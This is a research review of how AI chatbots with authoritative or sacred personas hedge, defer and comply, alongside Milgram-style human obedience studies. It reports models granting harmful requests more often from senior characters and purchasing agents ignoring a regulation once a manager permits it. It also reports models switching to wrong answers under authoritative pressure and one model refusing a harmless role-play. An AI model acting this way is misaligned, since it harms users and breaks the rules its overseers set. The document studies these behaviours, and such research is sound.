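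Two exceptions matter for religious chatbots. When spirits were real in the village and the forecaster credited one, Sonnet's contrast on spiritual causes was 14.4, compared with 3.0 when he read the post. This version of the study is the closest to a sacred persona, since the system prompt supplies both a character and a world in which the supernatural exists. Guan warns that Sonnet may have been playing a believer rather than working out what follows if spirits exist. The second exception is that DeepSeek's confidence in claims such as "God answers prayer" rose 31.5 points when the better river forecaster made them. GPT-5's rose 10.7 points, and the other four models' hardly changed. Skill at predicting water levels is no evidence about prayer, so DeepSeek did extend a speaker's authority where it didn't belong, though that part of the study had only one response per prompt.

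### Which subjects belong to a sacred speaker?

In politics, newer models also respond to the combination of speaker and subject. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports tests in which models scored the strength of the same argument under different names. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy 0.639 out of 1 when it came from College Republicans and 0.359 when it came from the anti-war group CODEPINK. It scored a civil-rights argument about the same under both names (0.721 and 0.742). A fixed preference for one group would have produced similar gaps on both arguments. GPT-4o showed little of this pattern.

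Loi suggests that such scores can reflect both how good the argument is and whether the source would really have made it. The New-Age statements may have had the same problem. A physicist who talks about "faith and empathy" sounds out of character, so a model might score the statement lower because the attribution seems wrong.

Naming a source may also affect a model's ratings without affecting what the model does. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), changing only the line that named a text's source changed ratings slightly, but models corrected every wrong earlier answer whichever source the line named. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference between sources.

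The models that Guan tested mostly gave speakers more weight on their own subjects, and did not treat a sacred speaker as an authority on everything. They would probably give a doctor's opinion on a bad back more weight than a guru's. But many people regard morality as a religious leader's subject, so the models could give extra weight to a priest's view of right and wrong. None of the claims Guan tested was about whether an act was right, and the acts tested in 2023 came with reasons but no named speaker. Researchers could test for this effect by attributing the same approval of the same harmful act to a priest, a philosopher and a doctor.

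Even that experiment would test only how the model evaluates someone else's testimony. A model told to speak as the priest writes the testimony itself, and its caution about other people's spiritual claims may not extend to its own.

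## Do models hedge less when told to speak as an authority?

Models state more confidence when they play an expert than when they play a layman, even if their answers are no more accurate. The main evidence is a 2025 test of three older models. Models probably also state more confidence when they speak as a god, prophet or sage, but no published study appears to have measured hedging in these roles.

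### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

A model can be unsure of an answer and still state it flatly. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, separate three things that people often call "confidence":

- Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer. Researchers can read it from the probability the model gives to each option, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the commonest answer comes up.
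- Stated confidence is what the reply expresses, either in words such as "probably" or as a percentage.
- Perceived confidence is how sure the model seems to a reader.

Terranova and colleagues showed hedged answers to native speakers of seven languages, who gave a lowest and a highest estimate of the model's confidence in each answer. Their ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi, so a hedge doesn't correspond to one number. Japanese readers gave lower estimates for the most confident phrases in their language than readers of the other six languages gave for theirs.

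Across 23 versions of open models answering multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities tracked accuracy best, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges. Stated percentages did worst, and models favoured multiples of five. In a smaller check with open-ended questions, hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities, though neither did well. An experiment on personas therefore shouldn't rely on asking a model speaking as a god to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

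Models also choose their words poorly when describing the uncertainty in forecasts they are given. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models forecasts with known probabilities and seven phrases to choose from, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase for the same forecast, but they did not reliably pick stronger phrases for higher probabilities. They were even worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was, and giving them the key figures directly did not solve the problem. This general weakness, which the default assistant would share, could explain some of a god persona's misplaced certainty.

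### How to count hedges

The easiest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list. *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of whether models change their answers when challenged, counts words such as "perhaps", "might" and "but", and describes its lists as lightweight proxies. Its software looks for these strings of letters anywhere in the text, even inside longer words. It would therefore miscount hedges in a god persona's answers, because "Almighty" would count as a hedge for containing "might", and so would the "May" in "May you be blessed".

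A second model can score hedging by meaning instead. The judge model in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4. It gives points for wording that limits the speaker's own claim, but not for filler or total surrender ("you're completely right"). More hedging always gets a better score. That suits a study of how to disagree without provoking an argument, but it would be a bad rule for plain facts, where hedging misleads.

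Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score hedging against the model's internal confidence. A judge model rates how decisively the reply makes each claim, from 0 to 1. The researchers then generate 20 more replies to the same question and work out how far they support the claim, also from 0 to 1. The score for a reply is

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence.

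In one example, GPT-4o-Mini was asked for the screenwriter of the film *Partner* and answered, "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." The answer's decisiveness was 0.25 and the model's internal confidence was 0.10, so the faithfulness score was 0.85. The answer was wrong, but the hedge roughly matched the model's confidence. If the model had replied "Kumaar", with a decisiveness of 1, the score would have fallen to 0.10. By this measure, dropping a hedge is an improvement when the model's answers agree with one another and a fault when they don't.

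The measure reflects how consistent a dogmatic character is, not whether it has good grounds for its verdicts. A god persona that always condemns divorce would give the same verdict in all 20 extra replies, so its internal confidence would be 1 and "It is a sin" would count as perfectly faithful.

It is also hard to detect a drop in hedging when the default assistant barely hedges. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, mostly about facts, science and maths. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average decisiveness was close to the maximum of 1 even when their uncertainty was high. To detect an effect of authority, researchers would need questions on which the default assistant does hedge, and moral questions are likely to be among them.

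### The same question, answered twice

Suppose a user's father wants her to quit her job and look after him, and she asks whether it would be wrong to refuse. The two replies below are invented, and their hedges are in bold.

- Default assistant: "It is **probably** not wrong to refuse. **Most** traditions teach a duty to care for parents, though **they differ** on how much a child must give up. You can keep your job and arrange help for him, but **I don't know** how ill he is."
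- Sage: "It is not wrong to refuse, my child. A lamp that burns all its oil in one night lights no one tomorrow. Keep your work, and sit with your father each evening. **Perhaps** he fears the empty house more than the illness."

The assistant's reply has four hedges in 45 words (8.9 per hundred), and the sage's has one in 42 (2.4 per hundred). The word list from *Who Flips?* doesn't include "probably", so using it would give a count of two for the assistant ("though" and "but") and one for the sage.

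Where the hedges fall matters more than how many there are. The sage is tentative about the father's feelings but certain about the verdict, which the user will act on. Leaving out "probably" may do little harm if refusing really is acceptable, but leaving out "I don't know how ill he is" is worse. The right answer could change if the father has a month to live, and the sage knows no more about him than the assistant does.

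### Shy, humble and self-aware characters

A description of a character can change how well a model hedges, but making the character timid doesn't reliably improve its hedging. One of the prompts Liu and colleagues compared gave the assistant "a shy and bashful personality" and told it to be cautious. They added this to a plain request to hedge and tested it on three sets of factual questions. The faithfulness score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.57 to 0.54 in GPT-4o-Mini. It rose from 0.58 to 0.62 in Qwen2.5-7B and did not change in two Llama models. One likely reason for the falls is that a shy character hedges everything, including what the model is sure of.

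The method that gives *MetaFaith* its name worked better. Its most successful prompts describe the model as precisely aware of its own uncertainty and list phrases with matching probabilities, such as "highly likely" for 87%. On questions about mostly obscure films, books and people, this raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. With the list alone, the score was 0.68 or 0.69, so the description seems to have helped too. The description credits the model with exceptional self-knowledge, so an impressive character may hedge well if it is impressive because it knows the limits of its knowledge.

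*A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (Ross, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes an older case, a coding assistant named after the sage Socrates that ran on OpenAI's Codex model. The first prompt introduced it as an "expert", and the assistant stated its answers as plain facts, sometimes wrongly, and could resist correction. The name alone evidently did not make the assistant admit ignorance, as the historical Socrates famously did.

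Ross and colleagues then added the word "humble" to the prompt and rewrote its sample answers to sound less sure, with openings such as "I think you would do something like this". The assistant became less overconfident and easier to correct, though they tested this only informally. They also made both changes together, so "humble" may have mattered less than the sample answers, which the model could copy.

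### Experts and an omniscient librarian

The best test of how authority affects confidence is *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions in groups of ten, at levels from high school to PhD. Each model played an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. It answered the questions and, in a separate prompt, predicted how many it could get right.

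All three models predicted higher scores for themselves when speaking as experts than as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. As a made-up example, a model might answer six questions correctly in either role but predict nine as an expert and four as a layman.

When Llama and Claude played people described only by race, gender or age, they tended to predict lower scores than they achieved. This suggests that the extra confidence came from the word "expert" rather than from role-play itself. Playing an all-knowing god might therefore raise a model's confidence, while playing a humble monk might lower it.

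However, real experts score higher than laymen, so a model that predicts nine out of ten when playing an expert may be describing the character correctly rather than making a claim about itself. Xu and colleagues also measured predicted scores, not hedges in ordinary prose. A model could predict a high score and still write "I believe" in its answers.

Other studies also found that expert roles don't make models more accurate, though they did not measure confidence. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve scores on difficult academic tests. Telling models to play a layperson or a young child often lowered their scores, so a model playing a layperson may sometimes be right to hedge more.

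Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas also lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a brief expert description and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers suggest that following a persona instruction interferes with recalling facts. If so, a god prompt full of titles and scripture could make a model less accurate while making it sound more certain, though nobody has tested this.

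The nearest thing to an infallible persona is in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which uses a prompt telling a model to play "an omniscient research librarian" who knows the answer to every query with certainty, however obscure or private. A matching prompt describes a careful librarian who admits when a detail can't be verified. One test question is about the cost of rewiring a 1972 house in Cleveland, and an honest answer depends on details the user hasn't given. The researchers designed the omniscient prompt to produce made-up facts. It also requires the style of a definitive reference book, so it can't show the effect of claiming omniscience without that requirement.

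Some "authoritative" chatbots hedge less because they are instructed to. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) prompted its authoritative agents to express less uncertainty, ask fewer questions and use "we" more often. It based these instructions on evidence that high-ranking people use words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" less often than their subordinates. A model could have learned that pattern from human writing and might follow it without being told to, but this design can't test that. A fair test would use a prompt that gives the persona high rank but no instructions about wording.

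Style could also remove hedges without any claim to authority. Gemma left out its warning about legal advice when steered to speak as a grand, theatrical judge.

### Questions of faith with no persona

The default assistant is not a neutral baseline on religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, then asked for the model's thoughts. They covered every possible switch between 14 religious and non-religious identities, in both directions, for a total of 182 questions per model. GPT-5.4 rated the replies from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

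Each of the 20 models treated joining and leaving differently for at least one religion. On average, they favoured becoming Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh over leaving those faiths, but favoured leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Israelsen and colleagues don't assume this is prejudice, since religions differ in what they demand of members and in how readily they accept converts. Models also differed in how forceful their replies were. For every religion, more than 20% of Grok 4.20's replies strongly encouraged or discouraged the change. A god persona running on Grok should therefore be compared with Grok's default replies, not with another company's assistant.

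The researchers also looked for persuasive techniques in 28 of the replies and found appeals to authority in 17, including references to clergy, scholars, scripture and documented evidence. The sample contained four replies at each of the seven ratings, so it had a larger share of extreme replies than usual, and the figure can't be used as an estimate for replies in general. One author identified the techniques, and the researchers did not count hedges.

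These replies appealed to someone else's authority. Suggesting that the user talk to a priest implies that the model's own view isn't final, so this kind of appeal can work like a hedge. A god persona has no higher authority to send the user to, so it could score lower on appeals to authority than the default assistant while sounding far more certain.

Some of the Jesus chatbots that Anné Verhoef questioned spoke about hell with this kind of certainty, but a developer's instructions to follow a particular doctrine could have produced it even without the persona.

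## Do models yield to speakers of higher status?

Models yield slightly more often to speakers of higher status. In simulated conversations published in 2026, models went along with harmful requests from senior characters 2 to 4 percentage points more often than with those from junior ones. In a different test, a manager's permission to ignore a rule had a much larger effect on some models. But nearly all of these experiments had the model taking orders, so they don't directly test a model that gives orders while playing a god.

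### Giving orders and receiving them

In a god chatbot, the developer tells the model "You are God", and the model, speaking as God, tells the user what to do. Obedience tests measure how readily a model drops a rule when someone with authority tells it to, so they are relevant to the developer's order. They are much weaker evidence about the advice the user receives, because a model that gives in to a bishop won't necessarily be dogmatic when it plays one.

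Deferring to authority and speaking with it are plausibly linked. Models learn from text in which people command as well as obey, so a model that has learned how a priest defers to a bishop has probably also learned how a bishop talks to a priest. Users can also claim sacred rank. Someone who writes "I am a prophet, and God has told me to stop my son's medication" puts the model in the subordinate's position, so tests of obedience apply fairly directly.

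### A bishop and a priest among 14 pairs

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play both sides of 14 unequal working relationships, including principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest. Each character had a short description, such as a teacher who likes creative ways of teaching maths.

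In the persuasion test, one character tried to change the other's mind about a topic such as funding for space exploration. In the compliance test, one asked the other for something a model should refuse. The researchers ran both tests with the senior character making the argument or request, and again with the junior one.

GPT-5 then labeled each conversation by whether the other character had given in fully, partly or not at all. The researchers combined the "fully" and "partly" labels because human readers agreed with GPT-5 about 80% of the time when there were two labels, but only about two-thirds of the time when there were three.

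| Model | Persuaded by a junior | Persuaded by a senior | Complied with a junior | Complied with a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

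The senior character did better in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 6.4 points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 points for compliance. That consistency is better evidence than any single gap. Vijjini and colleagues mark Llama 8B's 6.1-point persuasion gap as statistically significant but not Llama 70B's 1.6-point gap, and they conclude only that the effects are present in most models. They describe ten persuasion conversations for each role pair. Three of the pairs matched no topic, so that would be about 110 conversations per condition. With that few, even a 6-point gap could easily be chance, so either they ran more conversations or the gaps are less certain than the paper suggests.

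The paper also argues that larger models resist status better, but its figures for Llama 70B are inconsistent. In the main results, senior speakers persuade 18.5% of listeners and junior speakers 16.9%. An appendix gives 22.5% for senior speakers after five turns and the same 16.9% for junior speakers. That gap of 5.6 points is nearly as large as in the small models.

Vijjini and colleagues do not report separate results for the bishop and priest pair, so readers cannot tell whether priests gave in to bishops more than accountants did to finance chiefs. Even separate results would not isolate the effect of sacredness, because the priest is a religious figure too. A better comparison would have a bishop and a manager make the same request to the same employee.

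The design also changes both characters at once. When the bishop does the persuading, the model playing the priest may be meeker because it has been cast as the junior, and the bishop's arguments may also be more forceful. Models do write differently as seniors. GPT-5's senior characters used "I", "me" and similar words for 0.77% of what they said, compared with 1.15% for junior characters, and used "we" and "our" more (3.71% against 3.15%). Human leaders show the same pattern. This is the part of the study closest to a god persona, because it concerns how a model talks when its character has higher status, but a change in pronouns is very different from endorsing harm.

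"Harmful" was a broad category here as well. One request was for a dirty joke, and in a sample conversation a judge presses a lawyer to explain why a neighbour called Kristen is so annoying. A small rise in compliance with such requests may not carry over to dangerous ones.

Most of GPT-5's harmful compliance disappeared when the prompt defined the term and told the model to show none. GPT-5 then gave in to juniors 0.2% of the time and to seniors 0.3%. With the same instruction, Llama 8B still gave in to juniors 5.3% of the time and to seniors 6.8%.

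### Milgram's experiment with simulated people

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023; first released in 2022) simulated this experiment with a version of GPT-3. The model wrote the actions of 100 named participants, one shock at a time. After each action, it classified whether the participant had given the shock, held back or quit. If the participant held back, the program added one of the experimenter's scripted demands to continue.

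Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the last of the 30 shocks, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 volunteers. Of the 25 who quit, 23 did so after the 20th shock, when the victim starts pounding on the wall. Obedience among Milgram's volunteers also fell most once the victim protested.

But the model was writing a story about what "Ms. Wagner" did, and nobody ordered the model itself to hurt anyone. A model could write an obedient character and still refuse the same order itself. Some models would not even write the story. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a similar experiment because it kept apologising that it could not pretend.

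Zakazov and colleagues gave the participant a personality and ran each version 50 times. The table shows the average level at which the participant stopped. Some averages are above 30, the number of shocks in Milgram's experiment, so they are best compared only with one another.

| Model | Least agreeable | No personality given | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
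| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

When GPT-4o played a highly agreeable participant, it always quit before the victim began pounding on the wall. Making the participant more or less conscientious had no significant effect. The experimenter gave the same orders throughout, so the differences came from the participant's personality.

Research cited by Zakazov and colleagues found the opposite trend in humans. More agreeable people gave stronger shocks, possibly because they found it harder to disappoint the experimenter. The models seem to have treated "agreeable" as meaning "kind". Their agreeable characters showed remorse and apologised to the victim, and Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the trait measured how good or evil the character was.

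### Could the models be remembering Milgram?

Milgram's experiment is famous, and the models' training text almost certainly describes it, so a model could reproduce the result from memory. To check whether this was happening, Aher and colleagues invented a new experiment, in which participants believe they are finding out which voices keep drivers awake and have to "submerge" the driver whenever he drives dangerously.

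Again, 75 simulated participants continued to the end and 25 quit. They quit most often after the 20th submersion, when the driver stops driving and honks the horn, and after the 22nd, when he goes silent. Because the story is new, word-for-word recall is unlikely. The model could still have recognised the pattern, since both stories have an authority, a victim and a protest after the 20th step. Aher and colleagues accept that the new story resembles the original.

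Zakazov and colleagues argue that recall is not a problem because their model writes about "The Teacher" in the third person, and so describes how such a character would behave rather than what psychology papers present as right. But a model trained on accounts of the experiment would also have learned that most teachers carried on. The reversed result for agreeableness is better evidence against recall, since a model repeating the published findings would have got the direction right. However, the published finding on agreeableness is much less famous than the experiment itself, and the models may never have learned it.

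The reversal also makes these simulations a poor substitute for human participants. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that this is true of language models in general. They found that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on human responses from psychology experiments.

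### A manager's permission

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested decisions that models make in their own role, rather than in a story about somebody else. Twelve models each acted as a purchasing assistant for an imaginary company. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. Certified suppliers charged at least $5,200 for the order, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

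When the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers and did not mention a fine, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. Okamoto and colleagues tested authority with a weaker wording, which said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. When they added a manager's permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance even more. Five models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then chose a certified supplier at most 4% of the time, however large the fine.

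These results may not reflect deference to rank alone. The weaker wording left some doubt about what the regulation required, and a manager might reasonably settle it. The company had also told the assistant to keep costs down, so the assistant already had a reason to do what the permission allowed.

Claims of authority by the employee using the assistant were less effective. With a small fine, GPT-OSS-120B still followed the regulation 67% of the time when the employee wrote "I know what the regulation says, I'm making the call". When the employee pleaded a deadline, it did so only 9% of the time, and no other model followed the regulation more often. If religious requests work the same way, the urgency in "God needs me to act tonight" may influence a model more than the mention of God.

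The results for the manager and the employee may differ because the manager's permission came with the company's own instructions, while the employee's claim came in the chat. The words "You are God" also come in the developer's instructions, so a model may accept them more readily than a user's claim to be a prophet. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) found that three newer models rarely acted on a forged message authorising a forbidden edit, although it ran very few trials of each.

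### An expert's opinion

A speaker's standing can also make a model change its answer to a factual question. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. Once a model had answered, the researchers suggested a new option, which was always wrong, in one of three ways:

- Neutral wording asked the model to consider the option.
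- Assertive wording said that the user believed it was correct.
- Authoritative wording said that the attending physician, or a panel of senior economists, had just reviewed the question and suggested it.

Models generally switched more often as the wording became more authoritative. Guo and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model gave in because it was unsure. They asked most models each question 100 times beforehand and calculated the entropy of the answers:

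H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of answers that went to each option. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. With the neutral wording, GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5% of the economics questions where H was 0 and on 21.9% of the others.

On the economics questions, the authoritative wording made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to give in even when they had been certain. It had this effect on GPT-5.4 only when the model was unsure. Guo and colleagues did not test moral or religious questions. A model's answers to those may vary more from one attempt to the next, and if so, a guru's endorsement could influence them more than it would answers about economics. Guo and colleagues plot the effect of the wording but don't give a rate for each version, so its size is hard to compare with other results. Some of this switching is reasonable,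 since a physician's opinion is evidence about a diagnosis.

One large test, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), found that the level of authority behind a policy made no significant difference to whether simulated opponents went along with it in public. The test simulated groups of 20 people discussing a policy that 16 of them privately opposed. The policy's backing ranged over five levels, from a weak signal from peers to an order from the top. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents went along with the policy in public. But the main prompt told the opponents that they wanted to fit in, which may have produced so much conformity that authority could add little.

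### Rank compared with character

A character's personality has changed models' behaviour far more than a speaker's rank has. The guard result in the table comes from the 2024 prison simulation.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the person asking | Harmful requests granted | 2.0 to 3.7 points |
| Rank of the person persuading | Listeners persuaded | 1.6 to 6.4 points |
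| Guard abusive instead of respectful | Toxic messages | 37 points |
| Participant least agreeable instead of most, GPT-4o | Average level at which the participant stopped | 33.9 instead of 5.5 |

Standardised effect sizes make the comparison a little fairer. The difference between the least and most agreeable participants is about 0.9 standard deviations in Llama 3.3 70B, 1.1 in DeepSeek V3 and 6.4 in GPT-4o. The effects of rank, which are differences in percentages, range from 0.04 to 0.16 on Cohen's h, a roughly similar measure on which 0.2 counts as small. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt can vary very little, which inflates the figure for GPT-4o, but the agreeableness effects in the other two models are still several times larger than any effect of rank.

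GPT-4.1 granted 9.8% of harmful requests from seniors and 6.1% of those from juniors. The gap is only a few percentage points, but it is a relative increase of about 60%, which would matter in a product with millions of users.

The comparison is also tilted towards finding a larger effect for personality than for rank, because it used the two extremes of agreeableness but only colleagues a step or two apart in rank. A god outranks a worshipper by far more than that. The effect of rank might grow with the gap, although YS found no such growth over five levels of authority.

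## How far do people obey and believe sacred authority?

Many people will obey an authority they accept, even when it tells them to hurt a stranger, though in the best-known experiments the orders came from a scientist rather than a god. In a 2007 study, students behaved more aggressively after reading a scripture passage in which God commanded violence, especially if they were believers. But people in 24 countries found a spiritual guru less credible than a scientist.

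### Milgram's experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported on 40 men from the New Haven area who volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", so the volunteer was always the teacher.

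The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The volunteer sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and received a real 45-volt shock as a sample. The volunteer had to shock the learner for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, but the machine was fake and the learner felt nothing.

At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then made no further sound. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey coat, told the volunteer to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter gave up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended if the volunteer still refused after the fourth.

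Of Milgram's 40 men, 26 (65%) reached the last switch. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, five stopped there, and nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students at Yale to predict the result, and on average they expected 1.2% of people to reach the last switch.

Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter. One businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but obeyed to the end.

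Milgram's experimenter had no power to punish the volunteers, who could keep their $4.50 whatever they did. Milgram suggested that they obeyed partly because they trusted Yale, thought the research worthwhile and felt obliged to help. He also noted that they had little time to think and nobody to talk to about what to do. A believer who hears a divine command may feel more trust and obligation, and may expect punishment for disobeying, but might also have days to think about the command and could discuss it with a priest.

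### What made people more or less obedient

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment with small groups. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, leaving out two in which giving the last shock meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 volunteers, 43.6% went to 450 volts. The table shows some of the versions, and in all of those except the 1963 one, the learner also cried out.

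| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 1963 version, with pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner cries out (standard version) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Somebody else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number and goes | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
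| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two other teachers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Obedience was much lower when the experimenter left the room. This result doesn't clearly predict how people would respond to a divine command, because a believer may feel that an unseen God is always watching. Explicit orders mattered even more than the experimenter's presence. When volunteers could choose the shock level themselves, only one of 40 chose the highest, which suggests that few wanted to hurt the learner.

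The evidence that legitimacy matters is weaker than textbooks often suggest. They usually cite a version of Milgram's obedience experiment that he ran in a dingy office in Bridgeport, away from Yale, where 47.5% of volunteers obeyed fully. The learner in that version mentioned heart trouble at the start. Milgram had already run the same script twice at Yale with different actors, and 65% and 50% of volunteers obeyed fully. The Bridgeport figure is close to the 50% result, and Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of the setting.

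They also question whether people refuse to obey someone without official rank. In one version, the experimenter left and put an actor posing as another volunteer in charge of the shock levels. Eleven of the 20 real volunteers went to 450 volts. Only 4 of 20 did so when the actor suggested levels without having been put in charge. Haslam and colleagues attribute the low figure to the lack of a clear order. Another possible reason is that the actor in the first version had the absent experimenter's authority. Prophets and priests similarly claim the authority of an absent god when they speak for one.

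### Criticisms and a partial replication

Milgram wrote that nearly all the men in the 1963 study believed the shocks were real. But Haslam and colleagues report that many participants across the research programme seem to have had doubts, and that Milgram's notes suggest some versions were hard to take seriously. Anyone who suspected a trick had less reason to stop, so the obedience figures may be too high. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted replies and put extra pressure on participants.

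The experiment was also cruel to the volunteers. Milgram deceived them and badly upset many of them, which is why researchers today can't repeat the experiment in full. In 2009, Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts. Milgram explains in *The Perils of Obedience* that the learner in the standard version first demands to be released at that point, and that psychiatrists had predicted most people would go no further.

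Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment* reports that about 70% of Burger's participants obeyed, meaning they were ready to continue after 150 volts. This figure isn't directly comparable to Milgram's 65%, which counts people who continued to 450 volts, because some of Burger's participants would probably have stopped before then. Burger's result suggests that modern participants still obey past a first protest, but it can't show how many would continue to 450 volts.

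### An instrument or a follower?

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram argued that people who accept an authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out another person's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job properly, but not for the harm it causes. This would help explain why 37 of 40 volunteers continued when somebody else pressed the switch. It explains the volunteers' distress less well, though Milgram saw the distress as strain in people who had not fully handed over responsibility.

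The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*) proposed a rival account, "engaged followership", in which people continue because they identify with the experimenter and believe in his scientific work. They stop when they identify more with the learner, as they presumably do when he is a friend.

To test this, Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked social psychologists and students to judge how far a volunteer would identify with each person in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment. They then compared these judgements with the obedience rates, and the pattern supported their account. But nobody had measured identification in the volunteers, and some of the raters may already have known Milgram's results.

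*Meta-Milgram* doesn't settle the dispute, because it found that features of the experimenter and the learner predicted obedience about equally well. An explanation has to cover both. Nobody in Milgram's experiments claimed to speak for God, so the table below applies the two accounts to a case that neither was designed for.

| Question | Agentic state | Engaged followership |
|---|---|---|
| Who would obey a divine voice? | People who accept its right to command | People who identify with the god and its cause |
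| How would they feel? | Often reluctant, but not responsible | Convinced that they are doing right |
| What wording would work best? | A clear order | An appeal to a shared purpose |
| What if the order seems out of character for the god? | They might obey under strain | They would be more likely to doubt the voice |

Both accounts predict that believers would obey more than non-believers, so that difference wouldn't show which is right. A better test would be to compare "You must do this" with "Do this to protect our people", and then ask participants who was responsible for the outcome.

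### When God sanctions killing

In *When God Sanctions Killing* (2007), the psychologist Brad Bushman and his colleagues tested a more indirect effect of religious authority, whether people become more aggressive after reading that God approved of violence. The first group were students at Brigham Young University in Utah, 99% of whom believed in God and the Bible. The second were students at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, of whom 50% believed in God and 27% in the Bible.

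The Association for Psychological Science's *When God Sanctions Killing, the People Listen* describes an experiment in which all the students read a story adapted from the Bible. In the story, a woman is tortured and murdered, and her husband takes revenge on her attackers. The researchers told half the students that the story came from the Book of Judges and the other half that it came from an ancient scroll found by archaeologists. Half of each group read an extra verse in which the Lord commands Israel to take up arms against its own brothers.

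Each student then played a reaction game against a supposed partner. The winner could blast the loser with noise of up to 105 decibels, about as loud as a fire alarm. The researchers treated louder blasts as more aggressive.

At Brigham Young, students chose louder blasts if they thought the story came from the Bible, and also if they had read the extra verse. In Amsterdam, the supposed source made less difference, but the verse still increased aggression among non-believers, and more so among students who believed in God and the Bible. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the most aggressive students overall were believers who had read the biblical version with the verse.

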